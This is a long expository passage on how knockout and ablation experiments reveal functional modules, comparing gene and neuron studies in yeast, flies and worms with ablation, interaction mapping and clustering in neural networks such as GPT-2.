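Say the drug for module 1 raises the activity of both modules by 8 per cent, while the drug for module 2 raises module 2 by 8 per cent and lowers module 1 by 2 per cent. In matrix form, with one column for each drug,

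$$R=\begin{pmatrix}8&-2\\8&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=-\big[\operatorname{diag}(R^{-1})\big]^{-1}R^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-0.25\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The $-1$s on the diagonal are a convention. The other entries show that module 1 activates module 2 and module 2 weakly suppresses module 1.

The same matrix formula works for larger networks, where it can separate direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose module 1 affects module 3 only through module 2. Disturbing module 1 changes module 3, but the change in module 2 fully explains this, so the formula shows that module 1 has zero direct influence on module 3.

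*Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems* lists the method's main assumptions. The network must settle into a steady state, each module needs its own disturbance, and the disturbances must be small enough for their effects to be roughly proportional to their size. A complete knockout may violate the last condition. The mouse study measured responses after 30 minutes, long enough for signals to settle but too short for extensive changes in gene activity.

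The modules must also be well insulated. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* explains that researchers can calculate the influences on a module only by using disturbances that do not act on it directly. If the drug for module 2 also lowered module 1 directly, the calculation would wrongly include that effect in module 2's influence. Measurement errors can also distort the estimate. In the example, measuring the 2 per cent fall as 1 per cent would halve the estimated suppression.

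### Simulated ablations in a worm

The same logic applies when the parts are neurons. When experimenters destroyed two classes of neuron, AVA and AVD, in the worm *C. elegans*, it could no longer crawl backwards. Destroying either class alone did not have this effect. Testing every pair of neurons in living worms would be very laborious, so two teams simulated destroying each of the 38,781 pairs among 279 neurons.

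Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, modelled signals as spreading through the worm's neural wiring like ink, and defined modules as groups of neurons that held the signals for longer than expected. They deleted each neuron and each pair of neurons from the model and measured how much the groups changed. For a division into six groups, the most disruptive single deletions were of motor neurons. But of the pairs whose joint effect most exceeded their separate effects, 85 per cent included an interneuron, a cell that passes signals between other neurons.

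In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2019) calculated how many muscles the worm could control independently in response to touch. Deleting a pair of neurons reduced this number in 5,428 cases, but nearly all of these pairs included a neuron that already mattered alone. Only 57 pairs had a true joint effect, and they involved just 16 neurons. In one case, two muscles receive input from four neurons that probably carry only three independent signals. Losing either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals, enough to control both muscles separately, but losing both neurons probably leaves only one.

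Both simulations use simple rules for how signals spread through the wiring, so their predictions about behaviour still need testing in living worms. In an artificial neural network, by contrast, researchers can disable any pair of units and measure the effect on the network's real output.

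## What do knockout experiments show in neural networks?

Ablation is the neural network counterpart of a gene knockout. Researchers disable one part, run the network on many inputs and measure how much worse it performs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which removes attention heads one at a time, compares this to a knockout experiment. Ablation is much easier than knocking out genes, because researchers can disable any part, restore it exactly and try thousands of combinations. They can also delete an essential part and still run the network, whereas losing an essential gene can kill the organism.

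When researchers knock out a unit in a neural network, they have to choose a number to replace its output, because the next layer still takes an input from that unit. Gene knockouts don't require this choice because the protein is absent from the cell.

### What to put in place of the missing part

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets the part's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and is not guaranteed to be neutral. Mean ablation replaces the part's output with its average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on one other input.

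A toy network shows how much this can matter. Suppose unit A has an activation of 6 for pictures of cats and 4 for pictures of dogs, while unit B has 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. The network adds the two, subtracts 5, and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Ablating A in different ways gives:

| Replacement for A's activation | Result for a cat | Result for a dog | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
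| None (intact network) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 100% |
| Zero | −4.5 | −5.5 | 50% |
| Mean (5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Value from the other animal | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

Under mean ablation, A looks dispensable because B can do the task alone. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5 that the rest of the network is set up to subtract, so some of the damage is an artefact. Substituting A's value from the other animal gives the network wrong information, which is a harsher test than withholding information.

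The same problem arises in real models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Researchers can check such a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that this circuit scored lower when the ablated activations were replaced with resampled values than when they were replaced with means. The score also changed when the researchers cut individual connections instead of whole heads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and acknowledges that a stricter test, with values drawn from other texts, was much harder to pass.

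Researchers can also reverse the experiment by running the model on an unrelated prompt and restoring one part to its normal state. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Restoring one head in layer 9, a "name mover" that copies the right name to the output, raised this difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Yet corrupting the same head in a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. The head can do much of the task, but the model can mostly do the task without it. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the two rankings of heads barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.15.

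### Networks that learn the same thing twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ablated individual weights instead of units, because two computations can pass through the same unit and still use different weights. They trained a network, froze it, and then trained a mask that keeps some weights and deletes the rest. For each weight, the program learns a number $l_i$ and keeps the weight with probability

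$$\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

It adjusts these numbers so that the surviving weights do well on one chosen sub-task, while a penalty proportional to $\sum_i l_i$ favours deletion. At the end, it keeps every weight whose probability is above one half, and these weights are the functional module for that sub-task.

In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two-digit numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so the weights were partly specialised by operation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

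Another experiment tested whether networks reuse a module by training them to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. The networks learned a separate adder for each pair instead of reusing one. In a recurrent network, deleting the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100 to 2 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. Deleting the weights for the second pair did the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and neuroscientists treat it as the best evidence that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain. The separation was less clean in a layered network, where deleting the weights for the first pair left accuracy at 20 per cent on that pair and 94 per cent on the second.

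Csordás and his colleagues suggest that the networks did not share an adder because the same weights have to both carry information to the right place and transform it, and standard training does not easily separate these jobs. Similarly, when they trained a network on a series of digit-reading tasks, each with the pixels in a different order, the tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free ones.

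Training a mask is a search, so it might find weights that could do a sub-task instead of the ones the intact network uses. The deletions help check this by showing that performance depends on the weights in the mask. They also show that a network can pass a test for modules and still require repeated work to study, since someone who had understood one adder would have to start again on the other.

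### Removing two parts at once

Single ablations miss parts that back each other up, just as single gene knockouts do. The counterpart of epistasis is the interaction

$$I_{AB}=d_{AB}-d_A-d_B$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the damage from ablating each part alone and $d_{AB}$ is the damage from ablating both. Yeast geneticists multiply fitnesses instead of adding damage, but the two rules are closely related. A language model's loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. The sign is reversed, however. Damage beyond the prediction makes $I$ positive, whereas in yeast it makes epistasis negative.

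Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32. They ablated the model's early MLPs, replacing each one's output with its average over prompts in which the starting year ended in 01. The damage was the fall in the gap between the model's average score for later years and its average score for earlier ones. Ablating MLP1 lowered the gap by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is therefore

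$$I=1.107-0.374-0.517=0.216$$

so the joint damage was about a quarter more than the sum. Resample ablation gave a similar interaction of 0.194. The interactions for all four of the MLPs they tested were:

| | MLP0 | MLP1 | MLP2 | MLP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | – | −0.286 | −0.391 | −0.361 |
| MLP1 | −0.286 | – | +0.216 | −0.039 |
| MLP2 | −0.391 | +0.216 | – | +0.134 |
| MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.039 | +0.134 | – |

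MLP0 has negative interactions with the other MLPs because they use its output. Once MLP0 is removed, they contribute less, so removing them as well does less additional damage. MLP2 has positive interactions with MLP1 and MLP3, which suggests that it performs some of the same functions as they do.

A yeast geneticist would compare the rows of the table. MLP1 and MLP3 have similar profiles, since both interact negatively with MLP0 and positively with MLP2. Their interaction with each other is slightly negative, as expected for two steps in one pathway. The table therefore looks like a pathway through MLP1 and MLP3, with MLP2 as a partial substitute and all three receiving input from MLP0. With so few parts, this is only a plausible reading, but it shows how the genetic method would work.

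### Backup parts

The best-known backups in a language model are in the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the intact model preferred the right name by a margin of 2.57. Ablating the circuit's three main name movers together lowered this margin by only 0.28, about the sum of their separate effects, although these heads carry out the last step of the task. Other heads could still supply the name. When the researchers also ablated these backup heads, the damage was far from additive, whereas the damage from ablating a random set of the same size was roughly additive.

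A later head can act as a backup without a mechanism for detecting damage, because it reads from the residual stream, to which the name movers write, and its input changes when their output is missing. In the experiments by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, ablating one such head in layer 10 normally lowered performance by 0.05, but lowered it by 0.31 once the name movers had been removed. A head in layer 11 normally hurt performance but improved it after their removal. However, three heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they contribute all the time rather than compensating for the loss.

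The interactions can be large enough that ablating more heads does less harm than ablating fewer. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when it is missing. A circuit can therefore be a poor module even when it contains most of the important parts, because the effect of the parts outside it depends on whether the circuit is present.

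### Structural prominence and damage

If unusual weights marked the most important parts of a network, researchers could find those parts without ablating anything. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, tested this in 22 models of text and DNA. They use "row" to mean the weights in the last step of a transformer's MLP that write to one position in the residual stream. In each model, they ablated a row with an extremely high activation and compared the result with ablating five randomly chosen rows from the same layer.

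In 20 of the 22 models, knocking out the chosen row did more damage than knocking out the median random one. The effect ranged from a 0.8 per cent fall in loss to a rise to eight times its original value. The researchers then checked whether structure predicted the size of the effect. The damage had a correlation of only 0.07 with how far a single pattern dominated the row's response to its inputs. Its correlation with the overall size of the weights was 0.44, but this dropped to −0.04 in the ten models that generate text. Knocking out the largest other rows in the same layers did almost nothing, with a median rise in loss of 0.11 per cent. An extreme activation is therefore a good reason to test a row, but researchers can't predict from it what the test will show.

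Single ablations also missed the strongest effect in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA. Ablating one row raised the model's loss by 0.0218 and ablating another raised it by 0.0064, but ablating both raised it by 2.04. If the effects were independent, the model's typical confidence in the correct answer would have fallen to 97 per cent of its original value, but it fell to 13 per cent. Yeast shows the same pattern when a cell can survive losing either of two genes but not both. When the researchers halved the weights in both rows instead of deleting them, the interaction was only 0.053, so a mild disturbance would not have revealed how much the model depended on the pair.

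To see whether interactions mattered more generally, they ablated ten such rows of DNABERT-2 in various combinations and tried to predict the results of held-out combinations. Giving each row a fixed effect explained 58 per cent of the variation. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 79 per cent, and the pair described above had the largest term.

A text model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had a pair of rows with the opposite behaviour. Ablating the first raised the loss by 287 per cent, and ablating the second raised it by 2.2 per cent. Ablating both raised it by only 2.1 per cent, so ablating the second row cancelled almost all the damage from ablating the first. Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected a bug and repeated the measurement with independent code, which gave the same values. Similar cases occur in yeast, where some mutations do less harm when the proteasome is weakened. The neural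 network examples each come from a single model, though, and the researchers do not know why the cancellation happens.

### Overlap in a single-cell model

Geneformer is a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated its features rather than its neurons. Features are directions in a layer's activity, found by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express that activity as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. Many of Geneformer's features correspond to known biological processes, such as cell division.

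Kendiukhov removed features from the same process in pairs and in threes, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. On average, removing two features had 74 per cent of the effect predicted by adding their separate effects, and removing three had 59 per cent. The three-way tests covered eight sets of features and 5,000 cases, of which only 7 showed more damage than the sum of the separate effects.

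Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and that the redundancy deepens as more features are removed together, but the figures do not support the second claim. If removing any two features has 74 per cent of the sum of their separate effects, then pairwise interactions alone would bring the figure for three features down to 48 per cent ($2\times0.74-1=0.48$). The observed figure was higher.

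"Redundant" may also be the wrong word. In yeast, losing two genes that back each other up does more damage than the sum of losing each alone, while damage below the sum is typical of steps in one pathway. Damage below the sum could also mean that the effect has hit a limit, since a later feature that has already fallen to zero cannot fall further. The result is evidence for functional modules because it shows that features from one process overlap in what they affect, but it does not establish that the model has spare copies.

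Another experiment on Geneformer is similarly ambiguous. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks attention heads by how well they match known gene regulation. Removing the top 50 had no significant effect on the model's predictions, while removing randomly chosen heads did. Other parts of the model may back up the top 50 heads, or these heads may contribute little to the predictions. Distinguishing between these explanations would require joint ablations, in which the heads are removed together with possible backups.

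### Has anyone built a full interaction map?

Nobody appears to have mapped the interactions in a language model as completely as Costanzo and colleagues did in yeast, with the parts grouped by interaction profile. Existing maps cover small sets of parts that researchers already thought were important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a table of pairwise interactions among the heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, and the main and backup name movers form a strong block in it. But the researchers arranged the heads by their known roles, so the table does not test whether interaction profiles could have recovered those roles.

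*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives some reason to think they could. It covers all 45 pairs among ten heads of the same circuit. Heads with the same role tended to duplicate each other's work, while heads that perform successive steps tended to achieve together what neither could alone. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also covers every pair of heads in a circuit, this time in a network that classifies sprays of particles, but that circuit has only six heads and so 15 pairs.

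Interactions between single neurons may be less informative. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons for a behaviour in the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The interactions varied from prompt to prompt and did not add up to a consistent correction, so the researchers kept ranking neurons by their separate effects.

Other methods cover more of a model but measure something different. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in a 144-head model, finds that 717 are linked, and then ablates a community of heads. A link means that one head uses another's output, so ablating both need not have an unusual effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) groups heads that are active at the same time. In one model the grouping was three standard deviations better than chance,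 yet ablating the group improved the model's loss. Groups based on activity therefore need the same kind of check as groups of co-expressed genes.

Mapping the interactions between all pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, since there are only 10,296 pairs, compared with 23 million double mutants in the yeast map. Its MLPs, however, have 36,864 neurons, which form about 680 million pairs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the computation needed by ablating many heads of an 8-billion-parameter model at once, in different combinations, and estimating the interactions from the results.

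Researchers could also avoid double ablations by comparing the effects of single ones, as in Perturb-seq experiments on cells. Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 features in one layer of Geneformer, recorded the effect on every feature in three later layers, and found 1.4 million strong effects. Kendiukhov used the data to look for hubs, but grouping features with similar effects would be a natural next step.

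### Neurons or directions?

All of these maps depend on the choice of parts. If two functions both use every neuron in a layer, ablating neurons will always damage both, even if the functions are separable in some other way. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network needs two quantities, $a$ and $b$, for two different tasks. The activations are

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a-b$$

If one task uses $a$, another uses $b$, and two units have activations $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=a-b$, then setting $h_1$ to zero harms both tasks. Ablating the sum $h_1+h_2=2a$ removes $a$ and leaves $b$ intact. The directions for $a$ and $b$ in the layer's activity are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with both. If instead $h_1=a+b$ and $h_2=b$, the directions are not at right angles, and no rotation lines the axes up with both. A more general linear map can still separate $a$ and $b$,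 because $h_1-h_2=a$ and $h_2=b$.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a hierarchy of tests. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. Each block is a subspace of the layer's activity. At the strictest level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. At the next level, $Q$ may rotate the axes, and at the loosest it may be any invertible linear map that doesn't stretch some directions much more than others. They train $Q$ so that each function's block contains enough information for that function's task. Then they set one block to zero, convert the activity back and let the network continue.

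They score the result with a double-dissociation index. Each ablation has an intended effect, which is the drop in accuracy on the task it is supposed to impair, and a side effect, which is the drop on the other task. If $s$ is the smaller of the two intended effects and $c$ is the larger of the two side effects, then

$$\text{DDI}=\begin{cases}s-c & \text{if } s>c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

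Both ablations therefore have to be selective for a high score.

One of their recurrent networks sees moving coloured dots and has to report either the motion or the colour. Intact, it is right 87.2 per cent of the time on each task. Ablating the motion block lowers this to 50.8 per cent for motion and 83.6 for colour, and ablating the colour block lowers it to 55.8 for colour and 84.6 for motion. The index is therefore

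$$\min(0.364,\,0.314)-\max(0.036,\,0.026)=0.278$$

This score is higher than it looks, because guessing is right half the time, so losing all the relevant information would lower accuracy by only about 0.37. The result came from using a general linear map, while individual neurons and rotations both scored close to zero.

The main test used recurrent networks of 256 units trained on eleven tasks. It compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1.

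| How the blocks are chosen | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The table suggests that tanh networks separate the two tasks along directions that combine multiple units. Earlier researchers had found specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks, and concluded that the tanh networks lacked modules. Even a more careful search for the best set of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. One plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of network is that tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so aligning computations with single units has little benefit.

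Saha and colleagues also applied the method to pretrained image and language models, separating the content of a picture from its artistic style and the grammar of a sentence from its meaning. In one image model, blocks of neurons were barely selective, but a linear map produced a style block in which an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often as in the content block. The exceptions were the ResNets, where style was hard to separate at any level.

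These results are weaker evidence for functional modules, because the researchers did not ablate anything in the pretrained models. They only checked which images or sentences were close together in each block. Their work on the moving dots shows that information can be easy to read from a direction that the network hardly needs. A single direction predicted the motion signal well and another predicted the colour signal well, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

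### Could a learned map find modules in anything?

A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. With that much freedom, a program might be able to split almost any network into two apparent modules. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to rule this out.

For the moving dots, random linear maps that stretch the activity exactly as much as the learned maps, but in random directions, had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. New maps trained after shuffling the correct answers had an index of 0.01. These are the more demanding control because they went through the same training as the learned maps. For an image model, maps trained with shuffled labels for content and style were also close to chance.

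Other controls used pairs of functions that should not be separable. One of the eleven tasks is the same as another comparison of two stimuli but with a delay added, so a network that can no longer make the comparison should fail at both. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for this pair was at most 0.05 in the softplus network and zero in the tanh network. In another control, the program failed to separate the content of pictures of digits from the identity of the digit, which the content already determines.

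The method does not produce modules from noise or from functions that overlap completely, but it is less clear that a positive result means separate computations. In the two-neuron example, a linear map can separate $a$ from $b$ because the layer contains both quantities in different directions, whatever the network later does with them. Two unrelated tasks usually need different information, so they might pass the test even in a network that processes everything together. Ablating the block at every time step makes the test harder to pass, because the damaged network still has to run correctly on the other task. A useful control would be a recurrent network with random internal connections, in which only the output weights are trained. If it scored as high as the fully trained networks, the separation would come from the inputs rather than from anything learned inside the network.

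The method also requires researchers to name the two functions in advance. A map trained to separate motion from colour can only test that division, whereas yeast geneticists can place a gene of unknown function by comparing its profile with thousands of others. Eleven tasks give 55 possible pairs, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle more than two functions at a time.

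## Do clusters in the wiring do separate jobs?

Clustering a network's connections is much quicker than ablating its parts one by one. But the clusters indicate function only if each group of strongly connected parts also does a separate job. Biologists know of networks where this isn't true, though they have proved a limited version of the claim for one kind of module.

### Fly genes that share their wiring

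In the early fruit-fly embryo, four "gap genes" (*hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*) mark out broad bands along the body, which later genes use to lay out the segments. The four genes mostly repress one another. As the embryo develops, the boundaries between bands stay still towards the head, while those further back drift forwards. The network is too small and densely connected to have clusters, so these two behaviours don't come from separate clusters of genes.

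Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, looked for modules by deleting genes from a computer model, which they had fitted to measured protein levels. At each position along the body, they removed one gene at a time and checked whether the others still behaved normally. In each of three regions, the model could do without one gene:

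| Position (0% = head end) | Gene not needed | Genes in the circuit | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | Still |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | Still up to 52%, then drifting |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | Drifting |

All three circuits have the same wiring. In each, two genes strongly repress each other, and weaker repression links all three genes in a loop. The circuits behave differently because their interactions have different strengths and they receive different signals from proteins supplied by the mother. Each circuit, simulated alone, moved the boundaries much as the full model did, except that the third became inaccurate beyond 63 per cent.

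A partition can't represent these modules, because *Krüppel* belongs to all three and each of the other genes belongs to two. Yet the modules can respond differently to the same change. If *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* more strongly, the point where drifting begins in the middle circuit moves towards the head. The front circuit contains the same connection, but its boundaries don't move however strong the repression is. These results come from simulations, although earlier experiments support the model's account of how the genes interact.

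### A definition that links structure to behaviour

In *Modularity of biological systems*, Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by defining modules differently. They study Boolean networks, in which each gene is either on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from the current states of its regulators. A module is the largest possible set of genes in which one can get from any gene to any other by following the arrows from regulators to the genes they regulate. Every feedback loop therefore lies inside one module, and any influence between two modules runs in only one direction, no matter how many connections there are between them.

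A Boolean network eventually settles into a steady state or a repeating cycle. Either is called an attractor, and biologists often interpret attractors as types or conditions of a cell. Kadelka and colleagues proved that one can find all of a network's attractors by working through its modules in order. One of their examples has four genes with the rules

$$x_1\leftarrow x_2,\qquad x_2\leftarrow x_1,\qquad x_3\leftarrow x_2\text{ AND }x_4,\qquad x_4\leftarrow x_3$$

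The first module, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can stay at 00, stay at 11, or alternate between 01 and 10. It influences the second module, $x_3$ and $x_4$, but the second does not influence it. If the first module stays at 00, the second must end at 00. If the first stays at 11, the second can settle into any of the same three patterns. If the first alternates, the second can either stay at 00 or alternate in step with it. The whole network therefore has 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 attractors.

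The saving is small here, but a network of 60 genes has about $10^{18}$ states, while a module of 20 genes has about a million. The original theorem covered only the attractors. *Dynamics Decomposition of Boolean Networks* (Veliz-Cuba, Kadelka and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the paths that lead to them.

The method also helps find ways to control a network. In a 69-node model of pancreatic cancer, Kadelka and colleagues worked through the modules and found three nodes that a treatment could control to make the cancer cell die. A search of the whole network also found that three nodes were needed. However, *Modular control of Boolean network models* (Murrugarra, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2024) notes that working module by module does not guarantee the smallest possible set.

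The theorem's usefulness depends on whether real networks divide in this way, and many do not. Of 122 published Boolean models of cells, 113 had at least one module with more than one gene, but only 30 had two or more such modules. The gap genes would form a single module, because their feedback loops overlap. The theorem describes how the behaviour of the modules combines, but it does not show that each module has a recognisable job, which Kadelka and colleagues leave for future work.

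This definition is of little use for most neural networks. A layered network has no feedback, so every unit would be a module by itself. In a fully connected recurrent network, all the units would form one module.

### Testing clusters in image classifiers

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters in image classifiers have distinct functions. They applied spectral clustering to graphs built from weights and to graphs built from correlations between activations, either across the whole network or one layer at a time, which gave four methods. They then compared a cluster's units in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

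They looked for two properties. A group is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy more than removing a random group does. It is coherent if its units respond to the same features, which the team measured in three ways:

- **Shared image.** A program adjusts an image to activate the group as strongly as possible. A high total activation suggests that the units respond to related features.
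- **Certainty.** The network classifies that image. If it strongly favours a few classes, the group may be specific to them.
- **Uneven damage.** The team removes the group and subtracts the smallest fall in accuracy for any class from the largest. A big difference suggests that some classes depend on the group more than others.

The team ran each test on five kinds of network with all four clustering methods, making 20 comparisons per test:

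| Test | Comparisons passed |
|---|---|
| Importance | 19 of 20 |
| Coherence: shared image | 15 of 20 |
| Coherence: certainty | 4 of 20 |
| Coherence: uneven damage | 2 of 20 |

A pass means that unusually many clusters scored higher than most of their random counterparts, but the typical cluster may not have. In 13 of the 20 importance comparisons, the average score was below the level expected if clusters and random groups did equal damage. One method passed easily on a network for small colour photographs, even though its average score there matched that of a cluster doing about half as much damage as a random group. Clustering therefore found some unusually important groups among many unimportant ones.

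The clusters mostly failed the two tests that involve classes. They might still have jobs, since a cluster that detects fur or straight edges would help with many classes. But none of the tests checks for a double dissociation, so they cannot show that two clusters do different jobs.

The clearest sign that clusters do separate jobs came from a small side experiment by Hod and colleagues. They clustered the first-layer units of networks trained to add two side-by-side digits, the task described earlier. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of units were less selective. This is a favourable case because the task has separable parts.

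Clusters might also pass because they contain near-copies of the same unit. Such a group would respond to one image and might do a lot of damage when removed, without carrying out any larger task. Hod and colleagues argue that near-copies are not the whole explanation, because clusters based on activations should pick them up more easily than clusters based on weights, yet did not reliably score higher. They also tested networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should contain fewer copies. The results on importance were mixed, with stronger evidence for the activation-based clusters than for the weight-based ones. The coherence figures they give for these networks match the figures from the removal tests almost digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.

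### What drives a unit and what it affects

Near-copies do appear in networks trained with dropout, according to *Clustering units in neural networks*. Lange, Rolnick and Kording trained 249 small networks to read digits and searched for the partition of each hidden layer with the highest modularity score, Q. Dropout raised Q more than either of the weight penalties they tried, although they had expected it to lower the score. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units in each cluster became more alike, perhaps so that one could stand in for another that was switched off. Higher modularity of this kind has little to do with dividing a task into parts. The same effect could also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in the experiments by Filan and his colleagues.

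The main experiment compared eight measures of whether two units have similar functions. "Upstream" measures compare what drives the units, either by whether their activations vary together across images or by whether they are sensitive to the same pixels. "Downstream" measures compare what the units affect, either by whether changes in them alter the same outputs or by how much the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the activation of the other. The experiment used each of these four measures with and without a correction for overall size.

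Partitions based on two upstream measures usually agreed well, as did those based on two downstream measures. But there was little agreement between upstream and downstream partitions of the same layer. To see how this can happen, take four units:

| Unit | Driven by | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left half of image | Output 1 |
| B | Left half of image | Output 2 |
| C | Right half of image | Output 1 |
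| D | Right half of image | Output 2 |

Grouping the units by what drives them gives two modules, A with B and C with D. The modules become A with C and B with D if the units are grouped by what they affect. Both groupings describe the units' functions correctly.

The disagreement was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The initial disagreement is expected because a unit's incoming and outgoing weights start out unrelated. Training a network to read digits may do little to align them, so a task with clearer parts might produce better agreement.

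The distinction may help explain the results of Hod and colleagues. Their clusters usually passed the shared-image test, which concerns what drives a group, but usually failed the uneven-damage test, which concerns what the group affects. Both teams also grouped individual units, so they could have missed modules that lie along combinations of units, like those that Saha and colleagues found.

### How separate must two modules be?

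Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built two recurrent modules of 25 neurons into a network and tested whether they specialised, instead of looking for modules in a finished network. Each module receives its own handwritten digit. The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore identify its digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

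Inside each module, every neuron connects to every other. Between the modules, only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections exist. For every connection inside a module there are $p$ between modules, so a share $1/(1+p)$ of all connections is internal. Chance would put half of them inside, which gives

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

This is 0 when all the connections between the modules exist and approaches 0.5 when there are none.

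Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. First, they froze the trained network and trained a separate program to identify each digit from the activity of one module. A specialised module should reveal its own digit much better than the other digit. Second, they trained a program to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and measured the loss in accuracy. Third, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how much a module's activity changed.

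Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply as Q approached its maximum. At a Q of 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections run between the modules in each direction, and together these make up a tenth of all connections. The clusters in the pruned digit readers of Filan and his colleagues were far less separate, although the number of groups differs, so the two results can't be compared directly. An earlier version of the experiment, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons. Two of its three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which leaves about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the modules in each direction.

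These results may underestimate how much the modules divide the work. The first two measures test what a program can learn from a module's activity, but a module may receive information about the other digit without using it. Finding out what a module does would require ablating it and measuring the network's own answers.

Béna and Goodman also found that the modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one digit revealed much about the other. The modules specialised more when one saw digits and the other saw letters. When both modules saw both digits, their size mattered more than the number of connections between them, and they specialised only when each was too small to identify both digits alone. So a wiring diagram is not enough to predict specialisation, which also depends on the inputs and on the network's spare capacity.

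Tasks that get their own parts of a network may still share other parts. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on several tasks under a sparsity constraint developed compact parts for particular tasks, as well as computation that the tasks shared.

### Recovering a structure known in advance

A method for finding modules is hard to score when nobody knows what the right modules are, so Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, trained networks on tasks with a known structure. In the simplest task, outputs 1 and 2 depend only on inputs 1 and 2, while outputs 3 and 4 depend only on inputs 3 and 4. A network could solve this task with two halves that never interact.

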